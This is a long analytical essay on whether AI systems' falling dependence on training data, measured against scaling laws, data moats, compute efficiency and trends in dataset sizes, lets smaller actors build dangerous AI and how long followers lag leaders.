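# Does falling dependence on data change which actors can build dangerous AI?

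## What training data is and why it was thought to protect large firms

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from, such as text, images, sensor readings, records of customer behaviour, and examples labelled with the right answer. Through the 2010s, the best systems tended to be those trained on the most data, and the largest companies held the largest collections. Many analysts concluded that a lack of data would keep newcomers out of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have since found ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer examples, to train models on text generated by other models, and to let systems improve by practising against themselves. If access to data was the barrier and that barrier is now falling, more companies, governments and private groups should be able to build powerful systems, including dangerous ones.

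*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) calls the idea that better data efficiency would erode the lead of data-rich firms "only partially correct". Data efficiency is how well a system performs for a given amount of training data. When it rises, a newcomer with little data can do more, but an incumbent can apply the same method to a far larger collection and may earn more from the better system that results. The effect on misuse is also mixed, since defenders gain new abilities along with attackers. The paper's model leaves out the cost of computation. This omission matters a lot because most techniques that save data require something else instead, usually more computing power and sometimes a model that another developer has already trained. A group short of data may well be short of those too.

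### How training uses data and computing power

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, so a novel of 90,000 words comes to about 120,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

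In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between two answers, or on its own attempts at tasks after a person or program has graded them. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed.

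Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Pretraining takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the corrections. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

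DeepMind built Chinchilla to test a prediction. With a fixed budget of operations, a developer can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot, and nobody was sure which was better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, a scaling law, to the results:

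L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit.

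The published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the curve and found that the first team's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla itself is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97.

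The formula gives a rough first estimate of how far computing power can replace data. Suppose a developer has only half of Chinchilla's text, or 700 billion tokens. The data penalty rises from 0.075 to 0.097. To return to a loss of 1.97, the developer can enlarge the model from 70 billion to about 170 billion parameters, which by the 6ND rule raises the compute for the whole run by only about 22 per cent. Replacing the first half of the data therefore takes little extra compute. Further cuts in data are increasingly hard to offset, and below roughly 190 billion tokens even an infinitely large model could not reach 1.97, because the data penalty alone would use up the whole margin above E. These figures extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the curve, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

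Developers concluded from Chinchilla that they needed more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold larger computing budget on a model 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and under a quarter of the text, and beat it across a wide range of tests. The best ratio was about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio barely changes as budgets grow because α and β, the exponents for how quickly error falls with model size and with data, are nearly equal. Newer formulas fit better in some cases, and *Skaling* (2026) cuts the prediction error on one large set of training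 runs by almost half, but Chinchilla's formula remains the common reference.

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's account of the 2026 safety report. That is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 13 times as much text as Chinchilla used. Actual demand can be higher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

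### Who holds which data

Token counts hide the differences between kinds of data. In *Small Data's Big AI Potential*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021) write that "data is not fungible". A model cannot learn to read an X-ray from a billion payment records, for example. At least five kinds of data matter here, and they have different owners.

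Public web text, which supplies most pretraining data, is the weakest of the five as a barrier to newcomers. No single company owns it, and anyone with enough bandwidth and storage can copy a large part of it, though sites can block the programs that do the copying and copyright holders can sue.

Records of how people use a product, such as their searches, purchases, payments and chatbot conversations, belong in practice to the company that runs it. A rival without customers cannot produce them. The investor Kai-Fu Lee gave mobile payments as an example in an interview with CBBC Focus, saying that Tencent and Alibaba together had over a hundred times more data than PayPal.

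Paid expert work consists of answers, corrections and grades from professionals such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. Whoever commissions the work owns it, so the barrier is money, and the current price affects how many developers can afford to keep competing.

Training environments are simulated tasks with a way of scoring attempts. For instance, a model might have to complete an order in a copy of an office program, while a script checks whether it did. These environments are very different from a traditional dataset because the model generates its own experience inside them. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe them as central to how the leading laboratories now train models, and cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. The laboratories keep most of their environments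 private. Prime Intellect, a start-up, runs an open hub for sharing them, and its co-founder Johannes Hagemann says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that the infrastructure for this kind of training is otherwise available only inside the big laboratories. Hagemann has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reported spending is consistent with his claim.

Specialised scientific data includes biological sequences, protein structures and the results of chemical tests. Biologists routinely deposit genetic sequences in public archives, drug companies keep their screening results private, and governments hold data such as geological surveys and climate records. These datasets are often tiny compared with the web, but lacking one can matter more than lacking a trillion tokens of ordinary prose.

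### The data moat

Investors call a lasting advantage from data a data moat. According to Andrew Ng in *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, a company has one if its access to data makes it hard for competitors to enter its business. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more data improves the product, a better product attracts more customers, and those customers generate more data.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, applied the argument to countries as well as companies. Lee (2017), in *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence*, put "massive data" first among five building blocks of AI and pointed to China's roughly 800 million internet users. Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* argued, in the summary by Fortune (2018), that AI was moving from an age of discovery, in which brilliant researchers determined who led, to an age of implementation, in which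 engineers need only be competent. Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020) gives the reasoning that a few mid-level engineers with much more data will usually produce a better algorithm than a world-class expert with less. Lee called China the Saudi Arabia of data and, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, thought it could overtake the United States in as few as two years. Lee repeated the argument to McGregor (2020), in *COVID gave China an edge in A.I. battle against the U.S*, saying that data drives AI and China has the most.

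People who repeated Lee's claim tended to leave out its condition. In the passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, "the quantity of data becomes decisive" only once computing power and engineering talent have reached a certain threshold. That is plausible when chips are plentiful and methods are settled, but it has little bearing on a period when the threshold keeps rising. Lee's examples also came from consumer products such as payments, where the company that runs the service keeps the records. Language models are pretrained mostly on text that no such company controls, so a country's lead in payment records does not give it a lead in pretraining data.

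### Early doubts

MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, argued in a study that volume was only one dimension of data and that the United States was ahead in quality and diversity, according to *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* in the South China Morning Post.

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019), Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dispute the idea that data protects large firms. They argue that, while most economies of scale make each additional unit cheaper, each additional useful piece of data costs more to find and adds less, because the collection already covers most of what it contains. Their main example is a customer-support chatbot. The first transcripts cover the common questions ("Where is my package?"), but people ask most questions only once, in their own muddled words. Coverage levels off at 40 per cent, after which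 more data brings no improvement. They also mention an unnamed start-up whose handful of engineers generated synthetic data, meaning training data that a program writes, and beat two incumbents that had decades of records.

This evidence is one chart and one anecdote from investors who fund challengers, and they concede that some moats hold, naming drug companies and credit bureaus such as Equifax. The diminishing returns are real, though, and the Chinchilla formula has them too. Doubling Chinchilla's text would lower its loss by 0.017, and doubling it again would lower it by another 0.013. But the formula has no sudden stop at 40 per cent. Returns shrink but never reach zero, so a firm with ten times the data stays somewhat ahead as long as the others cannot match its data.

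In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Hwang (2018) observed that several lines of research were replacing the need for data with a need for computing power. A robot arm can practise on virtual objects in a simulator, and DeepMind's AlphaZero had just reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by self-play, without any human games. Hwang says this substitution works only where the task is a contest or can be simulated faithfully, which rules out group social behaviour and ecosystems. Where it does work, a maker of farm machinery with decades of field records loses its advantage to anyone with enough computing power to simulate a tractor. Hwang expected the winners to be Google, Facebook and the few others that already owned the computers. On this account, concentration increases when data protects firms less, because every other industry loses the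 one asset it could bargain with.

Chahal and colleagues were more hopeful about small organisations. They grouped the ways of coping with little data under five headings: transfer learning, cheaper labelling, artificial data, Bayesian methods (which build in prior knowledge of the problem) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Such methods, they wrote, would lower the barrier for smaller players "on the data front". That claim covers only data, and they note that reinforcement learning often needs immense computing resources. Transfer learning, the fastest-growing of the five, depends on a model already trained on other data. In an example from CSET, researchers in Bangalore trained a model to find kidneys in ultrasound images from only 45 examples. So few were enough because the researchers started from a model trained on ImageNet, a public collection of millions of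 labelled photographs that someone else had paid for.

### Building, adapting and using a dangerous system

The Bangalore team adapted an existing model rather than building one from scratch. Building from scratch includes pretraining, which requires large amounts of text and computing power. Adapting means training a finished model further on a modest amount of new material. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and modify it. Using a model means typing requests into it, which takes no training data. Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion tokens, while the kidney finder needed 45 pictures. People who claim that "anyone can now build AI" usually mistake the small amount of data needed to adapt a model for the amount needed to build one from scratch.

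"Dangerous AI" can refer to two kinds of system. One is a leading general system, capable enough across many fields to do catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it or because its developers lose control of it. The other is a narrow model with a single hazardous ability, such as proposing changes that would make a virus spread more easily. The narrow model may be small, cheap and useless for anything else. A shortage of web text would slow the developer of a general system but hardly affect the developer of a virus model, who mainly needs a few specialised datasets.

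The amount of data needed to make deepfakes, a milder case of a narrow hazard, can depend heavily on whether an actor obtains a finished system or builds one. Tucker and colleagues cite a system that could imitate a person on video from as few as 32 frames, and remark that one needing thousands of hours of footage would have been much less disruptive. The developers of the 32-frame system had first trained it at length on a large collection of videos of other people, which anyone rebuilding it would also need.

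## Who gains when less data is needed: access and performance effects

Better data efficiency helps owners of both small and large datasets. Tucker and colleagues built a simple mathematical model to work out who gains more. Its curve f(d) gives the performance of a system trained on an amount d of data. They assume that more data always improves performance, and that beyond some point each further example improves it by less than the one before. Chinchilla's formula fits both assumptions if lower loss counts as better performance.

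An efficiency gain replaces this curve with a better one, and they write the new curve in three ways:

- f(d + c): every developer performs as if it had c extra units of data. This suits transfer learning and simulated data, which bring in material from elsewhere.
- f(a × d), with a greater than 1: every example counts as a examples. Better sensors could do this, and so could active learning, in which the system picks the most informative examples for people to label.
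- f(g(d)), where g is any continuous, rising function with g(d) greater than d. This general form includes the other two.

Since g(d) is larger than d and f always rises, a developer with a given dataset now gets a better system. Tucker and colleagues call this the performance effect. Since g is continuous, there is some smaller dataset d′ for which g(d′) equals the old d, so a developer can match the old performance with less data. This is the access effect. On a chart of performance against data, both effects describe the same shift in the curve, with the performance effect measured vertically and the access effect horizontally.

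### Three actors and a danger threshold

Suppose three developers hold 1, 10 and 100 units of data and are otherwise identical. A model gains a dangerous ability when its performance matches what today's methods achieve with 50 units, and a more dangerous one when it matches what they achieve with 500. The numbers are invented, but their ratios are enough to show the order in which the developers reach each threshold.

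| Data held | Worth after a tenfold gain (a = 10) | Gain needed for the first ability | Gain needed for the worse ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50-fold | 500-fold |
| 10 | 100 | 5-fold | 50-fold |
| 100 | 1,000 | none | 5-fold |

Before the gain, only the largest developer has the first ability, and no developer has the more dangerous one. After the gain, the middle developer also has the first ability (the access effect), and the largest has the more dangerous one (the performance effect). The smallest developer still has neither, and would need a further fivefold gain to reach the first ability.

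Adding data gives a different result. Suppose someone publishes material that is worth 90 units to everybody, such as a model already trained on related data. The three developers now have the equivalent of 91, 100 and 190 units, so all of them have the first ability and none has the worse one. The middle and smallest developers reach the first ability almost together, since they need 40 and 49 extra units. Addition cuts the hundredfold ratio between the largest and smallest developers to about two, whereas multiplication leaves it unchanged. The kidney finder that researchers in Bangalore trained on 45 images is an example of an additive gain. For anyone worried about small groups, a shared starting point is therefore a bigger concern than a method that makes everyone's data go ten times further.

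### What one more example is worth

The additive and multiplicative versions also differ in the marginal value of data, meaning how much performance one more example adds. It falls in the additive version because the developer has moved to a flatter part of the curve. In the multiplicative version, Tucker and colleagues say it rises "because of the chain rule". The slope of f(a × d) is a × f′(a × d), so each new example counts a times.

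That argument is incomplete, because the multiplicative gain also moves the developer to a flatter part of the curve, and f′(a × d) may have shrunk by more than a factor of a. If performance grows with the square root of the data, the marginal value does rise. If it grows with the logarithm, the marginal value doesn't change. Chinchilla's data penalty is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.366, so a tenfold multiplicative gain cuts the marginal value to 43 per cent of its previous level. An additive gain that brings the developer to the same point cuts it to about 4 per cent. Both kinds of gain therefore make an extra token less valuable in language-model pretraining, at least when performance is measured by loss.

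The marginal value of data affects how hard companies will try to collect more. Tucker and colleagues expect a higher marginal value to raise pay for doctors and lawyers who label data, and to strengthen the motive for surveillance. On Chinchilla's curve, efficiency gains would reduce both that pay and that motive, unless a small reduction in the model's loss is worth a lot of money. Companies would still have reason to keep the records they already hold, because the total value of those records would rise.

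### Why data-rich firms may still gain more

Tucker and colleagues give four reasons why the same improvement in performance may be more profitable for a large firm than for a smaller one.

Large firms can gain more from better data efficiency because they own complementary assets, such as customers and products. If it raises user engagement by 5 per cent at every company, the company with the most users earns the most. This argument holds up well for developers of general models, whose most important complement is now computing power. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company with that much capacity can sell a better model to more people and put the income into the next one. But the argument is about who can afford to lead, and a group that wants to cause harm doesn't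 need customers.

Winner-take-all markets are another reason. A method available to everyone leaves the ranking of developers unchanged, because whoever had more data still has more effective data. If all customers buy from the top-ranked developer, a newcomer earns nothing from its improvement. The market for general models does not fit this description very well. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its overall index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. When different models are best at different jobs, more than one company can stay in business.

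Some products, such as self-driving cars, are worth little until they pass a threshold of usefulness. An efficiency gain that lifts only one or two firms over the threshold makes the market more concentrated. General models have such thresholds too, but the leaders' advantage is temporary if efficiency keeps rising. In the three-actor example, the largest developer is the only one with the more dangerous ability from the fivefold gain until the fiftyfold gain, when the middle developer gains it too.

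The last reason is that improvements can still be valuable near a performance ceiling. A system that does a task correctly with probability p completes an average of p/(1 − p) tasks before its first error. That is 99 tasks at 99 per cent reliability and 999 at 99.9 per cent. This improvement of less than one percentage point makes the system about ten times as useful to someone who cares how long it runs without a mistake.

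This matters a great deal for general models that work as agents, because a long job has many steps and one error can ruin it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which every step must succeed independently. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, and one with an error rate of 0.1 per cent has an even chance of finishing a job of 693 steps. If a small developer starts at 1 per cent, a large developer starts at 0.1 per cent, and both cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in success per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points. But the gap in the length of job their models have an even chance of finishing grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

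Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. On any performance measure with an upper limit, a follower whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially eventually catches up, even if the leader's grows faster. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself barely grows. They also estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute on Chinchilla's curve, so scale alone is a very inefficient way to improve reliability.

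Whether the leader's advantage near a ceiling makes anyone safer depends on the kind of harm. Guiding a novice through a hazardous laboratory protocol takes a certain level of competence, and a follower whose model reaches that level can do the damage even if the leader's model is far better by then. The number of targets an attacker can hit has no such limit, so the leader's advantage can still matter there, as does the balance between offence and defence. The value of the last 0.9 per cent therefore explains why a leader may keep its customers, but it gives little reason to think that a fixed dangerous ability will stay with the leader.

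### From data to computing power

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same reasoning to money spent on training compute. A sum of money i buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce performance f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Performance for a fixed sum rises over time because both hardware and algorithms improve. Training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

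Pilz and colleagues then imagine three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the state of the art, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. As efficiency improves, the big spenders are the first to train a model with some new ability. The moderate spenders follow, and eventually individuals can do it too, but by then the big spenders have better models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous abilities will first appear at a few large developers and then spread. Governments and others have the time in between to prepare.

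Large developers may not reach every dangerous ability first, because some narrow models take far less compute to train. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. A modest laboratory could therefore build a narrow biological model with a hazardous ability before any large developer had done so and could give warning.

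### How long a follower waits

The length of the delay follows from the model in a few lines. Let the leader have resources R and the follower R/r, so that r is the number of times fewer resources the follower has. Let efficiency grow by a factor of g each year (g is now a plain number, no longer the function used above). An ability requires some amount E of effective resources. The leader reaches it at time t₁ and the follower at time t₂, where

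R × g^t₁ = E and (R/r) × g^t₂ = E.

Dividing one equation by the other gives g^(t₂ − t₁) = r, and therefore

delay = t₂ − t₁ = ln(r)/ln(g).

With g = 3, each tenfold gap in resources delays a follower by 2.1 years, so a follower with 100 times fewer resources waits 4.2 years. The delay doesn't depend on E, so it is the same for easy and difficult abilities.

A threefold yearly gain is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows the figure well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reviews estimates for training and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the figure at perhaps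 60, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

| Yearly gain (g) | Source of the estimate | Delay, 10 times fewer resources | Delay, 100 times fewer resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
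| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

These delays are calculated with resources measured in operations. If resources are measured in money instead, cheaper hardware also helps the follower. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, g rises from 3 to 4.2 and the delays fall to 1.6 and 3.2 years.

The formula also assumes that the follower's budget stays the same. A follower that doubles its spending every year waits only 1.3 or 2.6 years at g = 3. The leader's later spending does not change the delay for an ability it already has, but it lengthens the delay for the next one because it increases r. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses yearly growth factors of 1.4 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.57 for the leaders' investment. With those figures,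 a follower on a fixed budget falls a further 11 months behind every year.

Their own conclusion is much more favourable to the follower, because they measure the gap in loss instead of time. Returns to compute diminish, so each extra year of lead makes less difference to loss. With their numbers, the gap in loss peaks a little over three years after the two developers start from equal budgets, then shrinks towards zero. A follower can therefore fall further behind in years while getting closer in loss. For a fixed danger threshold, the time delay is the more useful figure because it determines when the follower crosses the threshold.

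Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small developers, which is a harder problem for the formula. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a gain of about 350-fold at about 10^22 operations, which they take as the trend for notable models in 2023. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from all algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, but they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year. In the extreme case modelled in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a developer whose compute stops growing eventually gains nothing from better algorithms, and the delay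 becomes infinite.

The largest model in the experiments behind this had only 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from released models also suggests that small ones have improved quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. At the frontier, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from compute. This is roughly the pattern Pilz and colleagues predicted, with existing abilities needing less compute while the developers who spend the most on it keep their lead.

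### Secrecy, copying and substitution

The basic model assumes that every developer uses the same methods, but in practice leaders keep many of theirs secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of the same compute as others. A private method increases the effective gap. At g = 3, a leader whose secret techniques are worth a factor of three gains one extra year.

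Copying can make the delay shorter than the formula gives, because the formula applies to a follower that trains its own model from scratch. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, the delay drops to zero for anyone with the hardware to run the model. A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs. The efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues measure include the use of such "teacher models", so part of what looks like clever engineering may be ability copied from those models. Copying may also help explain why cheaper open-weight models have often matched leading ones in less than a year, sooner than the formula gives for a tenfold gap at g = 3.

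The remaining omission is that data and compute can partly replace each other. Tucker and colleagues vary the data and ignore the cost of compute, while Pilz and colleagues vary the compute and assume there is enough data. Real developers have limited amounts of both, and a single ratio r cannot describe a follower with a tenth of the leader's text and a hundredth of its compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, extra compute can make up for losing half of the text, but a developer that loses nine tenths has to wait for better data efficiency, however many chips it buys.

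Who benefits also depends on how the efficiency gain comes about. If a new method extracts more from each token, a developer with little compute can use it at no extra cost. If the gain comes from generating ten times as much text and training on all of it, the developer must pay for the generation and a longer training run, so the benefit goes mainly to those who already have the computers.

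## Whether AI systems are in fact becoming less dependent on data

"Dependence on data" can refer to the amount of data in the largest training runs, the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance, the share that is private, or the price. These do not all change in the same direction. The largest disclosed training sets have grown by a factor of more than 4,000 since 2019. The amount of text needed to reach a fixed level of performance has almost certainly fallen, although nobody has cleanly measured by how much. The private share is mostly undisclosed, and is probably rising where it matters most. Ordinary web text costs a newcomer very little, while spending on data that teaches professional skills now totals billions of dollars a year.

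### Training sets since GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A public recreation of that dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens. The counts below for 2024 to February 2026 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that collects developers' own figures for open-weight models. The two newest counts come from the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

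| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 9 billion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (four of its six models) | November 2026 | 22 trillion |

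From GPT-2 to Llama 4 Scout, the largest training set in the table grew about 3.9-fold a year, close to the 3.7-fold that Epoch AI reports for language datasets. No later model in the table was trained on more than 40 trillion tokens. Had the trend continued, the largest training set would have reached roughly 300 trillion tokens by November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their token counts, so the plateau may apply only to developers that publish theirs.

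The counts are also less comparable than they look. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, fit more text into each token than others do. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, gives a count of 12.5 trillion tokens but says the same text would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. Counts also differ in whether they include repeated text. Our World in Data (2026) counts each distinct data point once, however often the model sees it, whereas developers often report the total that the model processed. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens by going through its text one and a half times.

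Part of the recent growth in training data is synthetic text. Meta used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1. K2-Horizon was trained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic. The remaining 12 trillion or so are fewer than Llama 3.1 was trained on two years earlier, so a larger training set does not necessarily contain more human writing. Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data.

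Training on a large amount of text also does not show that a developer needed all of it. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens as the largest. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times Chinchilla's ratio. Alibaba already had the text, so using all of it required only more computing time.

### The stock of public text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are worth training on, and they expect developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. The supply is larger before filtering. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words, but much of that is spam, duplicates and navigation menus.

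The stock of web text grows by a factor of about 1.03 a year, while compute grows by a factor of 4, according to figures cited in a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues on pretraining with limited data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now estimates that compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6.

Under Chinchilla's rule, the optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5-fold each year, text must grow 2.2-fold. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, for which the optimal amount is about 41 trillion tokens. At that pace, the leading run would need 300 trillion tokens roughly two and a half years later, around the start of 2028. Text written in the meantime would delay that date by less than two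 months. Developers would reach that point sooner if they train small models on far more text than is optimal under the rule, and later if they repeat text or generate their own.

The largest developers are approaching the limit of publicly available text, which smaller developers will not reach for years. A developer with a hundredth of the compute needs only a tenth as much text, so the public supply is still ample.

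### Private data and its price

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much training data is private. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scores the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training dataset, but only one adequately identified the public datasets in it, and none broke it down by subject. Disclosure has also got worse in some model families. Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data and the proportions in which it sampled them, but published no equivalent for later versions. DeepSeek's disclosure score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases.

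Developers' disclosures suggest some movement from free to paid text. DeepSeek lists both public web data and data licensed from third parties in its V4 model card, and Microsoft AI also mentions licences.

Private data may be a tiny share of a model's training tokens even where it is decisive. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports how much data was used to train two open models. The developers of SmolLM3 used 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, about 0.3 per cent as many. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the post-training data came to about 0.7 per cent of the earlier total. Both teams drew on open datasets, but post-training is the stage at which leading companies use expert answers and training environments.

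Leading AI companies spend heavily on data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, and notes that Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data, passed $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses this example to show how far data work has shifted from casual online workers to credentialed specialists. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes job listings for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

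Pretraining data has become easier to get. K2-Horizon's developers published their training data along with the code and the intermediate versions of each model, so a newcomer no longer has to assemble and clean a corpus of that size. The data barrier to pretraining is now low at any scale a newcomer can afford. Getting data for professional skills now depends on budget, which favours companies that already have customers.

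### Estimates of software progress

Most of the evidence cited for falling dependence on data is about compute. Researchers estimate software progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI counts better data as part of that progress. When the compute needed falls, the amount of text needed falls by a smaller proportion, and only if the developer shrinks the model and the dataset together.

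Developers sometimes save compute by training on more text, which makes them more dependent on data. Chinchilla beat Gopher this way, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute.

The estimates are very uncertain even as measures of compute. In the four studies of pretraining that Ho reviews, the central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, and the error ranges span 1.5 to 200. One method tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a chosen benchmark score. This can produce absurd results because there are so few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies progress of 5^12, or 244 million, times a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many releases and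 usually assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any date. Ho made that assumption in an earlier paper and now accepts that it could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. Neither method measures post-training well, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

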